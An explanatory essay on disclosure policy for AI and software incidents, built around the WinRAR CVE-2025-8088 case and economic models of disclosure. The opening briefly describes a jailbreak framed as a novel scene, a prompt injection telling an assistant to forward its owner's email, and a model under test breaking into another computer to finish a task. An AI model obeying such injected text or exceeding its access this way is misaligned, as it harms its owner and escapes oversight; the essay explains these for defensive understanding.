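# Whether publishing details of AI incidents helps attackers more than defenders

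## What an AI incident report contains and who can use it

An AI incident is an event in which someone breaks into an AI system or the company that develops it, someone misuses the system, or the system itself behaves dangerously, in testing or in ordinary use. The developer, or whoever discovered the problem, then has to decide how much to tell the public. An account of what went wrong can help other developers find the same weakness in their own systems, but it can also help the next attacker. Computer security specialists have argued over this choice for decades, mostly about flaws in ordinary software, and much of the vocabulary in the AI debate comes from them.

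AI incidents vary in kind. In a breach or theft, an intruder might enter a developer's network and copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. In a misuse campaign, people use AI to cause harm and don't need to break in. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) mentions criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent, such as a request for a dangerous recipe written as a scene in a novel. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material a model reads. For example, an AI assistant summarizing a web page might follow a hidden line of text that tells it to forward its owner's email. Dangerous model behavior may involve no attacker.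 For example, a model under test might be given a task on one computer and break into another to finish it.

### A software flaw from discovery to patch

The basic terms are easiest to learn from a case in ordinary software. WinRAR is a program that creates and unpacks compressed archives. On July 18, 2025, researchers at the security company ESET noticed a malicious file in an archive with odd-looking file paths. ESET's *Update WinRAR tools now* reports that a Russia-aligned group known as RomCom was emailing such archives, disguised as job applications, to companies in Europe and Canada. Each archive appeared to contain one harmless CV, but when the recipient unpacked it, WinRAR also wrote hidden files to places the recipient had not chosen, including the folder from which Windows starts programs at login.

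The weakness in WinRAR that made this possible is a vulnerability, something in a system that a person can use to make it do what its owner does not want. The specially built archive is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. The flaw was a zero-day because RomCom was using it before the public or WinRAR's developer knew of it. ESET told the developer on July 24. The developer put a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability, into a test version the same day and released the finished version on July 30. As far as ESET could tell from its monitoring, the campaign compromised none of its targets.

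The flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-8088. CVE identifiers are public labels for known software vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, they let people in different organizations know that they are discussing the same flaw. ESET also published indicators of compromise, the technical traces by which defenders recognize an attack. Its post lists hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for eleven malicious files and the addresses of four servers that the attackers used. A company could search its records for these to find out whether RomCom had already attacked it, which installing the patch would not show.

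A proof of concept is published code that shows a vulnerability can be exploited. Defenders can test their own systems with it, and attackers may be able to use it with few changes.

Attacks continued after the patch. In January 2026 Google's analysts attributed attacks through the same flaw to at least eight groups, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals and nation-state groups are exploiting a six-month old WinRAR defect*: four backed by the Russian state, one based in China and three financially motivated. By then, ready-made tools for building the malicious archives were publicly available. Google, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), calls a flaw at this stage an "n-day", meaning that a patch exists but the flaw remains on every machine where it has not been installed.

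### How much a report can give away

CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* notes that disclosures vary greatly in detail, from a general warning to a worked example of the attack. (CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes itself as the world's oldest coordinator of software vulnerability reports.) Most of a publisher's options fall into five levels of detail. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

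| What the report gives | In the WinRAR case | In an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| That something happened | WinRAR has a dangerous flaw; install the new version | An intruder entered the developer's network |
| The cause in general terms | An archive can put files where the user did not choose to put them | The intruder used an employee's stolen password |
| Indicators | File hashes and server addresses | The accounts and addresses behind a misuse campaign |
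| Step-by-step method | How to build such an archive | The order of requests that wore down a model's refusals |
| Working artifact | A tool that builds the archive | The jailbreak text itself, valid credentials, model weights |

A narrative describes what happened without including artifacts, which are materials a reader can use as they stand. Arguments about disclosure often ignore this difference, as Byrden (2004) complained in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, a mailing-list reply to an article on the subject. Byrden wrote that people who want an encryption system's method published do not want anyone to publish the keys in use. A developer could likewise leave out the password when describing how a thief got in.

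A publisher doesn't have to release the items in the table in order, and can share indicators without revealing the cause. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes are the easiest, because a trivial change to the file produces a new hash. Addresses and domain names are somewhat harder to replace. An attacker's tools and habits of working are the hardest to change, and they also take defenders the most effort to work out. Attackers can read a published list too, so the hashes on it are likely to go out of date soon. A description of the attacker's methods stays useful for longer, but it is also closer to instructions for carrying out an attack.

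Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a publication without code or tools is harder for less capable attackers and defenders to apply, but that it often prompts further work that lowers the barrier for both.

Many existing records of AI incidents contain little technical detail. In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues compared nine collections as they stood in June 2025 and marked only three as containing incidents that a reader could reproduce. Draft standards for AI incident reports build on an OECD scheme with 29 fields, including who suffered harm and what the impact was. None of the fields covers the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. A report that follows this scheme gives an attacker very little help, but it is also close to useless for an engineer who has to check another system for the same flaw.

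Bieringer and colleagues also point out that AI developers often keep their models and data confidential. An outsider may be unable to reproduce a reported flaw unless the developer discloses one or the other, whereas anybody can get a copy of WinRAR and check ESET's account against it. The amount of detail in an AI incident report therefore matters more, to both honest and dishonest readers.

### Do the attackers already know?

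Some people argue that secrecy protects nobody because attackers already have the knowledge. The WinRAR case partly supports this, since a second group began exploiting the flaw a few days after RomCom did, and the Russian security company BI.ZONE discovered it independently of ESET. People have made the same argument about AI. In 2019 a University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that researchers could study the threat, and published the code for building it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed one of the team, the justification was that malicious actors could easily build such a model anyway, that knowledge of the attack helps people prepare defenses, and that obscurity does not provide security.

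The opposing view is that publication gives some attackers information they lacked. A small criminal gang may be unable to act without a published report that a state intelligence service may not need, so Shevlane and Dafoe want all wrongdoers taken into account, not only the most capable. CERT/CC grants that adversaries can discover vulnerabilities whatever the discloser does, but adds that many vulnerabilities might never be exploited in attacks. For those, a published exploit could be the first that any attacker sees. Google's analysts, quoted in HotHardware's *Millions At Risk As Attackers Exploit This Alarming WinRAR Security Flaw*, say that "adoption is instantaneous" once a reliable proof of concept for a critical flaw reaches the criminal and espionage market.

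Both views can be right about different attackers, and the WinRAR case fits either one. Eight groups used the flaw within six months, possibly because publication had spread it. But somebody could also have sold the exploit privately, or the later groups could have worked it out by comparing the patched program with the old one. It is also unclear whether publication helped the first attackers. A similar WinRAR flaw became public on June 19, about a month before ESET saw the attacks, but ESET draws no link between the two.

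### Full and coordinated disclosure

People who find software flaws disagree about how to disclose them. Full disclosure means publishing everything at once, including the proof of concept, whether or not a patch exists. Its supporters argue that customers can then see what is wrong with their products and demand action from the vendor. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix the flaw, then telling the public on a date that the finder and the vendor negotiate. CERT/CC prefers coordination because it believes quick publication without a remedy only exposes the public to attack. When the date comes, the parties typically hold some details back; CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes withholding the proof of concept or other technical details while telling users enough to act. The American cybersecurity agency CISA, writing with the National Security Agency and Japanese,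 Dutch and British partners, also recommends coordination, but not indefinite delay. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw themselves and every additional party to the secret makes a leak more likely. It also tells vendors to avoid silent fixes, which are patches shipped without mentioning the flaw, because customers are far less likely to install them.

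### Harm with publication and harm without it

A publisher needs to compare the harm expected if the material comes out with the harm expected if it does not. Asking whether attackers "know" and whether defenders "benefit" is too coarse to guide the decision. Publication is bad for security if it raises the expected harm, even if many defenders find the report useful, and good for security if it lowers the expected harm, even though some attacker will learn from it.

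The comparison depends on what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, the chance that a party would have had the knowledge without the publication. This applies to defenders as well as attackers, since a warning doesn't protect people who already know about the danger. It also varies by reader and level of detail. RomCom learned nothing about the WinRAR flaw from ESET's explanation, though it did learn which of its servers ESET had found. An ordinary user needed only the instruction to update. Programmers whose own products contained WinRAR's unpacking code needed more, because ESET found that those products could also be vulnerable, and the programmers might not have realized that a notice mentioning only WinRAR applied to them. A criminal who could not have built the archive unaided might be able to attack with a working tool but not with only the general description.

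A flaw can become known even if nobody publishes it. The vendor may ship a patch that skilled readers can reverse-engineer, one of the parties may leak the details, or another researcher may find the same flaw. There are also options between full publication and silence. CERT/CC gives the example of a product with so few users that the vendor can contact each of them, in which case a public notice may be unnecessary.

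Shevlane and Dafoe reject an argument researchers sometimes make, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Every group in a field can make this argument, and the knowledge then comes out without anyone having weighed the risk. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The same reasoning applies to AI developers, several of whom may discover much the same flaw in their models at about the same time.

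There are also reasons to publish besides security. In *Incident reporting for AI safety*, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues write that reports let developers learn from each other's accidents and near misses, keep developers accountable, and inform policymakers and the public about the risks. They quote earlier researchers on why developers rarely report incidents unprompted. Developers have an incentive to report mainly good outcomes, and a developer that admits to an incident bears the embarrassment alone, while everyone benefits from the lesson. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave these wider benefits out of their analysis, but say that they may outweigh a loss of security.

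The two kinds of reason do not always call for the same level of detail. Stein-Perlman and colleagues want much more reporting but still call it dangerous to share active threats before anyone has fixed them. A legislator who wants to know whether a developer ignored warnings needs dates, causes and the extent of the damage, but usually not the text of a jailbreak. An outside researcher who suspects that the developer's account is wrong presents a harder case, because checking it may require the same material that an attacker would want.

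## Models of when disclosure helps defenders

Whether publication raises or lowers expected harm depends on how attackers and defenders react. Researchers in law, economics and political science have modeled those reactions, mostly for ordinary software or physical targets. Their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about what attackers already know and how fast anyone can repair the weakness.

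### Military secrets and software flaws

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Swire (2004) tries to work out when many computer security experts are right that "there is no security through obscurity" and when armed forces are right in their traditional view that "loose lips sink ships". Swire rates a disclosure on how much it alerts attackers to a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and on how much it improves the defense, either by teaching defenders how to fix the weakness or by telling more of them about it.

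| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

An army keeps the location of its land mines secret because disclosure would show the enemy a safe route, and the army has little to learn from outsiders. On the open-source view, publishing source code helps attackers little and lets outside programmers help with repairs. Many detailed AI incident reports probably belong under information sharing, where the same facts are valuable to both attackers and defenders, so the table alone is not enough to decide whether to publish them.

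Swire argues that software differs from a fort because hackers can attack it repeatedly. Many defensive tricks work best the first time someone meets them. In a draft of the paper, an attacker on foot has an 11 in 12 chance of falling into a hidden pit, which is a good defense if the attacker gets only one attempt. But hackers can easily keep attacking firewalls, mass-market programs and encryption methods, and learn from their failures. Swire calls the amount an attacker learns from each attack L. When attacks are easy to repeat and L is high, a hidden defense doesn't stay hidden for long, so the defender loses little by publishing it. When L is low, secrecy remains useful. Surveillance is Swire's clearest example of low L, since people who don't know that someone is listening learn nothing about the listener.

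By this reasoning, a public chatbot resembles mass-market software. Anyone with an account can try hundreds of phrasings and may learn something from each refusal. An intruder trying to enter a developer's network without setting off an alarm has fewer chances, so keeping the details of the alarms secret makes more sense.

Adam Shostack objected in *Swire on Disclosure*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that L is hard to estimate. A defender who underestimates it will expect a secret to last for weeks when attackers have nearly worked it out. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often difficult. Swire also thinks the open-source position implicitly relies on something like the strong form of the efficient-markets hypothesis, in which share prices already reflect all public and private information. Attackers would then already know everything relevant. Shostack replied that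 attackers only need to know enough, and that it is hard to tell how well the underground market in such information works. Swire answered that if attackers only need to know enough, they are closer to being fully informed, and there is less reason to withhold anything.

Aitel (2004), in *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, was much harsher about the draft. Aitel, of the security company Immunity, told Swire that analogies with the physical world do not work in information security and that someone who had never written an exploit could not see why. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" he asked, whereas anybody would notice a stolen chair. The objection weakens Swire's main claim less than Aitel supposed, because Swire already treats software differently on the grounds that attackers can easily repeat their attacks. But it does point to a gap, since the intruder may learn from every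 attempt while the victim doesn't know there was one and so can't say how much attackers already know. Swire (2005), in *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons*, called many of the comments from that mailing list helpful and pointed readers to the finished version.

The open-source case for disclosure assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defenses, and spreads those defenses to other people. Any of these assumptions can be false, so Swire does not always side with the open-source camp, and makes an explicit exception for passwords, private keys and the combinations of safes. The value of disclosure also depends on whether a defender can reach the right people privately. A military command can verify who its own people are and order them to change a procedure. A vendor with millions of unknown customers can do neither,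 so it has more reason to speak publicly. An AI developer is in both positions, since it can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone, but it can't order a competitor to check for the same flaw.

### Weaknesses that terrorists could use

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) model when a government that wants only to minimize society's losses should publish information that terrorists could use. They distinguish general information, which people can analyze to find unnoticed weaknesses, from target-specific information, which reveals a weakness the government has already found.

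The government and the terrorists both search a finite set of targets, and the more general information the government publishes, the faster both find weak ones. The terrorists would like to keep looking for a better target, but keeping operatives in the field costs money, and delay gives the government time to repair the weaknesses they hoped to use. At some point they attack the best target they have found. If the government finds and fixes weaknesses much faster than the terrorists find them, the attack comes early and rarely hits a high-value target. If the terrorists are much better at searching, any release does harm. Shapiro and Siegel consider such an advantage very unlikely because small underground groups have almost no capacity for research, although al Qaeda had that capacity in Afghanistan in the 1990s.

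One of their examples is US-VISIT, a fingerprint system meant to stop known terrorists at the American border. Two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could get past the system by reducing the quality of their fingerprints. They used the same data to find a remedy. Scanning more fingers from people with poor prints improved the system even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked. The system's managers had never asked anyone to look for the problem because they had never considered it.

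Publishing a weakness in a known target makes terrorists more likely to know about it, but it usually also makes an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose, as an invented example, that publication raises the chance that they know from 50 to 90 percent and cuts the chance that an attack works from 60 to 20 percent. If they attack whenever they know, the chance of a successful attack falls from 30 to 18 percent. But if they had only a 10 percent chance of knowing beforehand, the chance of a successful attack rises from 6 to 18 percent. The results differ only because the terrorists were less likely to know already in the second case. Shapiro and Siegel suggest asking whether people can see the weakness for themselves. Anyone can observe chemical tank cars passing close to the US Capitol, but it would take research to discover that airport swabs miss some class of explosive. When there are several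 targets, protecting the terrorists' first choice may send them to a second choice that the government values more.

Telling only the owner of a weak target can bring much of the benefit of public disclosure, if the owner wants to act. When American regulators set out which attacks nuclear power plants must be able to repel, they left out some weapons considered a threat in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought defending against them was too expensive. Shapiro and Siegel argue that public exposure can push companies to spend more on security than they would choose to. An AI developer is more like the plant owner than the model's public-spirited government, because much of the harm from a misused AI system falls on other people.

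### Deadlines for vendors

Software vendors also have a reason to delay patches, since their customers suffer many of the losses from an attack. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the protected period, which is the time a vendor gets to release a patch before a body such as CERT/CC publishes the flaw. Left alone, the vendor in the model always patches later than would be best for society, so secrecy leaves customers exposed for too long. Instant disclosure exposes them before they have a patch to install. The best policy is a protected period short enough to hurry the vendor but long enough for it to produce a patch.

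This result depends on the vendor being able to respond. The deadline affects the patch's quality as well as its speed, so a very short one might produce a poor patch. If a developer doesn't know how to remove a flaw from a model, a deadline won't make it release a complete fix, though it might still respond to the prospect of publication by restricting the model or warning its customers.

### Why a well-meaning finder might publish everything

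Critics of full disclosure often describe it as reckless or as a bid for attention. In the model of Nizovtsev and Thursby, in *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, honest users who want only to limit their own losses may choose it. There are W honest users and B malicious ones, all equally likely to find the flaw. An honest finder always tells the vendor, and then either publishes or keeps quiet. Publication sets off one large attack, in which each malicious user hits one system, after which the vendor patches at once and the trouble ends. The finder's expected loss from publishing is

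εCB/W

where C is the cost of being attacked, B/W is the chance of being among the victims, and ε, which is at most 1, discounts the loss for any delay before the attack. Keeping quiet postpones the large attack. But the vendor may do nothing, and malicious users go on finding the flaw for themselves and using it in secret.

The size of C makes no difference to this choice, because it multiplies the loss on both sides. Depending on the other values, every honest finder publishes, none does, or each publishes with probability

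α* = 1/(εW(1−δ)) − (B+W)(1−δ)/(δW)

δ is the weight a finder gives to a loss one period ahead compared with the same loss now, and a period is the expected time between two discoveries of the flaw. If the formula gives more than 1, everyone publishes, and if it gives less than 0, nobody does. Nizovtsev and Thursby run simulations with 2,000 users and δ = 0.99. If 100 of those users are malicious (a number chosen here for illustration) and attacks follow publication immediately (ε = 1), about 4 percent of honest finders publish. If a delay before attacks halves the discounted loss, about 9 percent do.

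Publication becomes more common when there are more malicious users and when the flaw is easier to find, because staying silent is then less useful. It becomes less common when users can write their own fixes or when the vendor commits to a release date. The working paper is inconsistent about how the amount of detail affects publication. According to its verbal explanation, finders publish more often when reports reveal more. Its formula, which is more believable, implies the opposite, because a detailed report leads to an earlier attack and so makes publishing more harmful.

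An equilibrium means only that no single finder would do better by acting differently. Nizovtsev and Thursby do find that public disclosure is good for society under some conditions, but they would prefer vendors to release fixes sooner, which would remove much of the reason for public disclosure. Their case for publishing also depends heavily on assuming that a patch immediately ends the attack. Without a patch, an honest finder who published would start an attack and have no way to stop it.

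### An equation for the number of attacks

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, start instead from the attacker's profit. Suppose a fraction n of all systems contains a flaw, and the owners of a fraction θ have patched it. An attacker who picks targets at random succeeds with probability n(1−θ), so k attacks produce kn(1−θ) successes on average. Each success is worth ρ to the attacker. Developing or obtaining the exploit costs a fixed amount C0, and each attack costs a further c. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

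ρkn(1−θ) − C0 − ck = k(ρn(1−θ) − c) − C0

Every additional attack adds the same amount to this total. An attacker who finds it worthwhile to attack at all will therefore carry on up to some capacity limit, κ, and will attack only if

C0 < κ(ρn(1−θ) − c)

(The article prints this condition with ρ multiplying c as well, but its own profit function gives the version here.) If there are N potential attackers, a share m of them know about the flaw, and a share F of those have a C0 below the threshold, then

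total attacks = N·m·κ·F

The model includes F because attackers differ in skill. A few are good programmers who can write an exploit with little effort, while others must wait until someone gives them one. Multiplying the total by n(1−θ) gives the number of successful attacks.

Publication raises m because more attackers hear of the flaw. It also makes exploit code easier to get, which lowers C0 and so raises F. If owners respond by patching, θ rises, and if they take other precautions, such as switching off the affected feature, n can fall. A higher θ makes each attack less likely to succeed and also lowers the threshold, so fewer attackers try. Once ρn(1−θ) falls below c, nobody attacks even with a free exploit, although some systems are still unpatched.

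The equation alone isn't enough to determine which of these changes is largest. Arora and colleagues called theoretical models "inconclusive" on this point and then counted attacks on honeypots (decoy computers).

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 potential attackers (N = 1,000) can each make 10 attacks a day (κ = 10), and half of those who know the secret have costs low enough to attack (F = 0.5). Every system has the flaw and nobody has patched it, so every attack succeeds. If 1 percent of attackers know the secret, there are 1,000 × 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 = 50 successful attacks a day.

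Now someone publishes the flaw, and half of all attackers learn of it. Successful attacks rise to 2,500 a day. A patch arrives after 10 days, and in this simplified example, owners install it at once on 99 percent of systems. Attacking is now less profitable, so F falls to 0.1, and only 1 percent of the remaining attacks succeed. That leaves 1,000 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 5 successful attacks a day.

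Publication leads to 25,000 successful attacks over the first 10 days, compared with 500 if the flaw had stayed secret. After that, it results in 45 fewer successful attacks a day than secrecy would, so offsetting the initial excess of 24,500 takes about 544 more days. If 20 percent of attackers had already known about the flaw, secrecy would have allowed 1,000 successful attacks a day. The initial excess would then be 15,000, and offsetting it would take about 15 more days.

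| Situation | Secret, per day | Published, first 10 days, per day | Published, afterwards, per day | Further days to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of attackers already know | 50 | 2,500 | 5 | about 544 |
| 20% already know | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5 | about 15 |
| 1% already know, no patch ever | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | never |
| 1% already know, 90% of systems patched before publication | 50 | 250 | 5 | about 44 |

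The first two rows differ only in how many attackers already knew. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which uses a separate game model, reaches the related conclusion that disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when a hacker needs few resources to search for a zero-day. The third row is the main concern for flaws in AI models, because without a patch or some other precaution, the daily harm from publication never falls below the harm from secrecy.

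In the last row, the vendor releases the patch first and 90 percent of owners install it before the details come out, which cuts the early losses to a tenth of what they were. This row assumes that attackers learn nothing from the patch itself, which is too optimistic. *Network Security*, an economic model of software updates, points out that disclosure with an update protects only the customers who install it and makes it easier for hackers to reverse-engineer the flaw. If a tenth of attackers worked out the flaw from the patch while half of the systems were still exposed, there would be 250 successful attacks a day before anyone had published an explanation. Releasing a patch early is still much better than publishing the details with no patch, but owners have to install it quickly.

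The example also keeps F at 0.5 after publication, which assumes that publishing doesn't make exploits easier to develop. If the publisher included a working exploit and F rose to 0.9, there would be 4,500 successful attacks a day and the wait would grow to about 989 days. The example could also err in the other direction. The first row assumes that 99 percent of attackers remain unaware of the flaw for a year and a half. If more of them rediscovered it in that time, secrecy would do more harm and the wait would be shorter.

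### From software to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their framework for published AI research rather than incident reports, but most of it fits the same equation. For attackers, counterfactual possession corresponds to m before publication, since they might discover the weakness themselves or hear about it from other attackers. How much publication adds depends on their capacity to absorb and apply what they read. Some attackers won't see or understand the report, and others will understand it but lack the money or skills to do the rest of the work, so those who gain most are between the incapable and the expert. Knowledge meant for defense can also help attackers, as when a description of a detection system shows them how to avoid it.

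Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders' prior knowledge and ability, and add three about the remedy. The first is how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem. The second is whether an effective solution exists, which depends on whether a superficial change is enough or the weakness is part of how the system works, and on whether defenders can detect and stop an attack. The third is how hard the solution is to spread. A website's owner can change its code for every visitor at once, but someone has to visit each door to install new locks.

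Ordinary software does well on these tests. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Master-keyed locks do worse. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because a centrifuge blueprint helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter.

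Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure helps defenders less in AI than in software, for three main reasons. The first is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. The criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice relied on people recognizing each other by voice, a habit that a software patch can't change.

They also doubt that automatic detection will compensate. Grover's developers filtered the fake-news model's output with a detector, and the articles that got through were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many new examples. Even a good detector may be impractical. Catching cloned voices, for example, could mean monitoring phone calls and wrongly flagging genuine ones.

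The third reason is that the defender is often a large technology company whose many AI researchers might well have made the discovery without help. In that case, the defender learns less from publication than a smaller attacker does. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does with software flaws.

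Incidents differ from research in ways that partly weaken this conclusion. After an attack, at least one attacker already has the knowledge, which isn't true of a laboratory result. But the equation depends on the share of attackers who know, and one gang among a thousand barely changes that share. Some AI incidents also involve no new kind of weakness. If a thief copies model weights through an unpatched server, the flaw is an ordinary software vulnerability, and the case for telling other companies is as strong as usual. The same company might have good reason to say much less about a jailbreak it can't yet block.

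### What the models leave out

Several of these models treat disclosure as a single event that makes a secret flaw public, but real publishers can choose how much detail to give. Shapiro and Siegel's model lets the government choose how much to release. The attack equation can also represent this choice, since a general warning might raise θ with little effect on C0 while a finished tool lowers C0 sharply. However, whoever uses the equation has to supply those separate effects. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the available forms of release instead of asking only whether to publish.

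The equation also weights all successful attacks equally and treats attackers' choice of targets as random. An espionage group that breaks into three defense companies may do more damage than a criminal who infects thousands of home computers. If publication drives the spies away but attracts the criminals, the number of attacks could rise while the harm falls. The reverse could also happen if patching reduces the number of attacks but the most valuable targets remain unpatched.

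Most of the models also don't explain what the person who holds the information will do. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive for disclosure from the competitive motive and argues that the incentives of those who write software or run systems may lead them to make choices far from what is best for everyone. When a company loses its customers' data, the customers bear much of the harm, so Swire thinks laws requiring notice are probably appropriate. He proposes letters to the people affected by serious breaches and, for less serious ones, a mandatory report to an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, which could collect evidence on how breaches happen.

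## How attackers respond to published vulnerabilities

If the attack equation is right, publication should tell more attackers about a flaw and make exploits easier to get. Researchers have tested this for software by counting attacks before and after a flaw became public, and by comparing the date of the first known attack with the date of the patch or public notice. The counts usually rise after publication, although most published flaws have no known attacks. Attacks also often begin before the patch or public notice. Of the flaws recently added to one large list of exploited vulnerabilities, almost a quarter were attacked on or before the day of publication.

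### Attacks on decoy computers

Arora and colleagues used 14 honeypots running Windows, Linux, Solaris and OpenBSD. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact these machines, which made attacks easy to recognize. The researchers recorded the traffic in nine periods of five to seven days each between November 2002 and December 2003. They drew 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and used attack signatures (patterns that link traffic to the flaw it targets) to count the attempts on each one.

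The study classed a flaw as secret until someone published it, published while it was public but had no patch, and patched once it was public and had a patch. The sample came from a public database, so every secret flaw in it eventually became public, and it omits flaws that attackers kept to themselves. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study, so the averages depend on a small number of frequently attacked flaws.

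Arora and colleagues first took the change in attacks on published flaws between periods and subtracted the change in attacks on secret ones. On average, publication added 0.74 attacks per host per day (standard error 0.33). They then used fixed effects, which compares each flaw with itself so that lasting differences between flaws, such as how common the affected program is, can't distort the result. With this method, publication added 0.11 attacks per host per day.

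The larger number is not robust. Part of it comes from a steep fall in attacks on secret flaws between the first two periods, not from a rise in attacks on published ones. The printed table also appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 per host per day between the third and fourth periods, but the table lists this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign lowers the average effect of publication to about 0.25, which is still an increase but closer to the fixed-effects result.

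### Why the estimates for patching disagree

The same correction changes the results for patches. The numbers below are changes in attacks per host per day.

| What happens to the flaw | Comparison of means, as printed | With the sign corrected | Fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret flaw becomes public without a patch | +0.74 | about +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Public flaw gets a patch | −0.48 | about 0 | +0.17 |
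| Secret flaw becomes public with a patch | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.28 |

As printed, the middle row shows patches reducing attacks under one method and increasing them under the other. The sign error may explain much of this difference, but the methods also have a real reason to differ. A patch protects the people who install it but also reveals to attackers where the flaw was. The balance between those effects changes over time, and the fixed-effects method treats the whole period after the patch as a single block.

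After allowing for the time since publication and since the patch, Arora and colleagues found that attacks on a public flaw dropped as soon as the patch came out and then rose slowly again. They think many users were slow to install patches and attackers were counting on it. The size of the drop is hard to believe, however, because their model puts it at about 31 attacks per host per day, when public flaws without a patch averaged only 0.45.

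Releasing a patch for a secret flaw also makes the flaw public for the first time. All the estimates show attacks rising then, though the increase found by comparing means could be due to chance. About 160 of the 328 flaws in the sample became public on the same day as their patches, making this the most common kind of disclosure.

On average, the first attack came 40 days after a vulnerability was published if there was no patch, and 16 days after if there was one. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches help attackers build exploits faster. That is plausible, but the honeypots used in the study recorded traffic on only 58 days in more than a year and would have missed any first attack on other days. Vendors may also be quickest to patch widely used programs, which attackers already prefer to target.

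Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied published exploit code instead of attacks. It matched 11,079 public exploits to CVE identifiers and found that they came out an average of 37 days after the patch, though 14 percent came out before it.

Honeypots can't measure how much damage attacks do, and they rarely attract intruders targeting a particular company. A rise in attacks soon after publication also doesn't necessarily mean more attacks in total. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure made attacks happen sooner but didn't change their overall volume.

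### Zero-days before and after disclosure

Zero-days seldom show up in honeypots because someone who has paid for a secret exploit has little reason to waste it on random machines. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used records from 11 million real computers whose owners shared data with the antivirus company Symantec. They took malicious files that Symantec had learned to recognize as exploits of known flaws and searched old download records for each file's first appearance. They identified a zero-day attack when a file had appeared before the flaw it exploited became public.

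Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, all disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously connected 11 of them with zero-day attacks. Attackers had used the flaws for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, an average of 312 days. Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* gives a median of eight months and describes the durations as minimums, because an attack may have begun before the first file in the records.

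Most of this early use was small in scale, with attackers using 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The exceptions were very large. Conficker, a worm that spread through a Windows flaw, infected about 370,000 machines undetected over more than two months.

Attacks on these flaws increased by up to 100,000 times after disclosure, but that often-quoted figure describes only the most extreme cases. According to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation*, attacks at least doubled for every flaw and grew hundreds or thousands of times for most. These ratios also don't show how many computers were under attack before disclosure. An increase from three computers to 3,000 is a thousandfold, but attacks that had already reached a million computers could do far more additional damage by doubling.

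The researchers also used different measures for the two periods, counting downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. Any early version of an exploit that Symantec never identified is missing from the first count, which makes the increase look bigger. The study had no comparison group. Some of the flaws may have become public because somebody noticed that attackers had begun to use them more widely, in which case attacks would have risen somewhat anyway.

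This increase is still too large for measurement alone to explain. Bilge and Dumitras also found that the number of different malicious files using these flaws grew by between 183 and 85,000 a day after disclosure. They doubt that attackers repackaging the same files could explain all of this growth, and think it more likely that other criminals had started to build the proven exploits into their own malware. Disclosure seems to have passed the first attackers' knowledge to many others. Among the flaws disclosed in those years that attackers went on to exploit, 42 percent came under attack within 30 days.

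### How fast attackers move now

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures time-to-exploit, the number of days from a patch to the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the average as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. The negative numbers mean that, on average, attacks began before the patch existed.

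An attacker who uses a flaw before anyone publishes it must have discovered it, bought it or heard about it privately, so silence would not have prevented the attack. Counting the time to exploitation from the patch complicates this slightly, because the number would also be negative if attackers learned of the flaw from a notice published before the patch.

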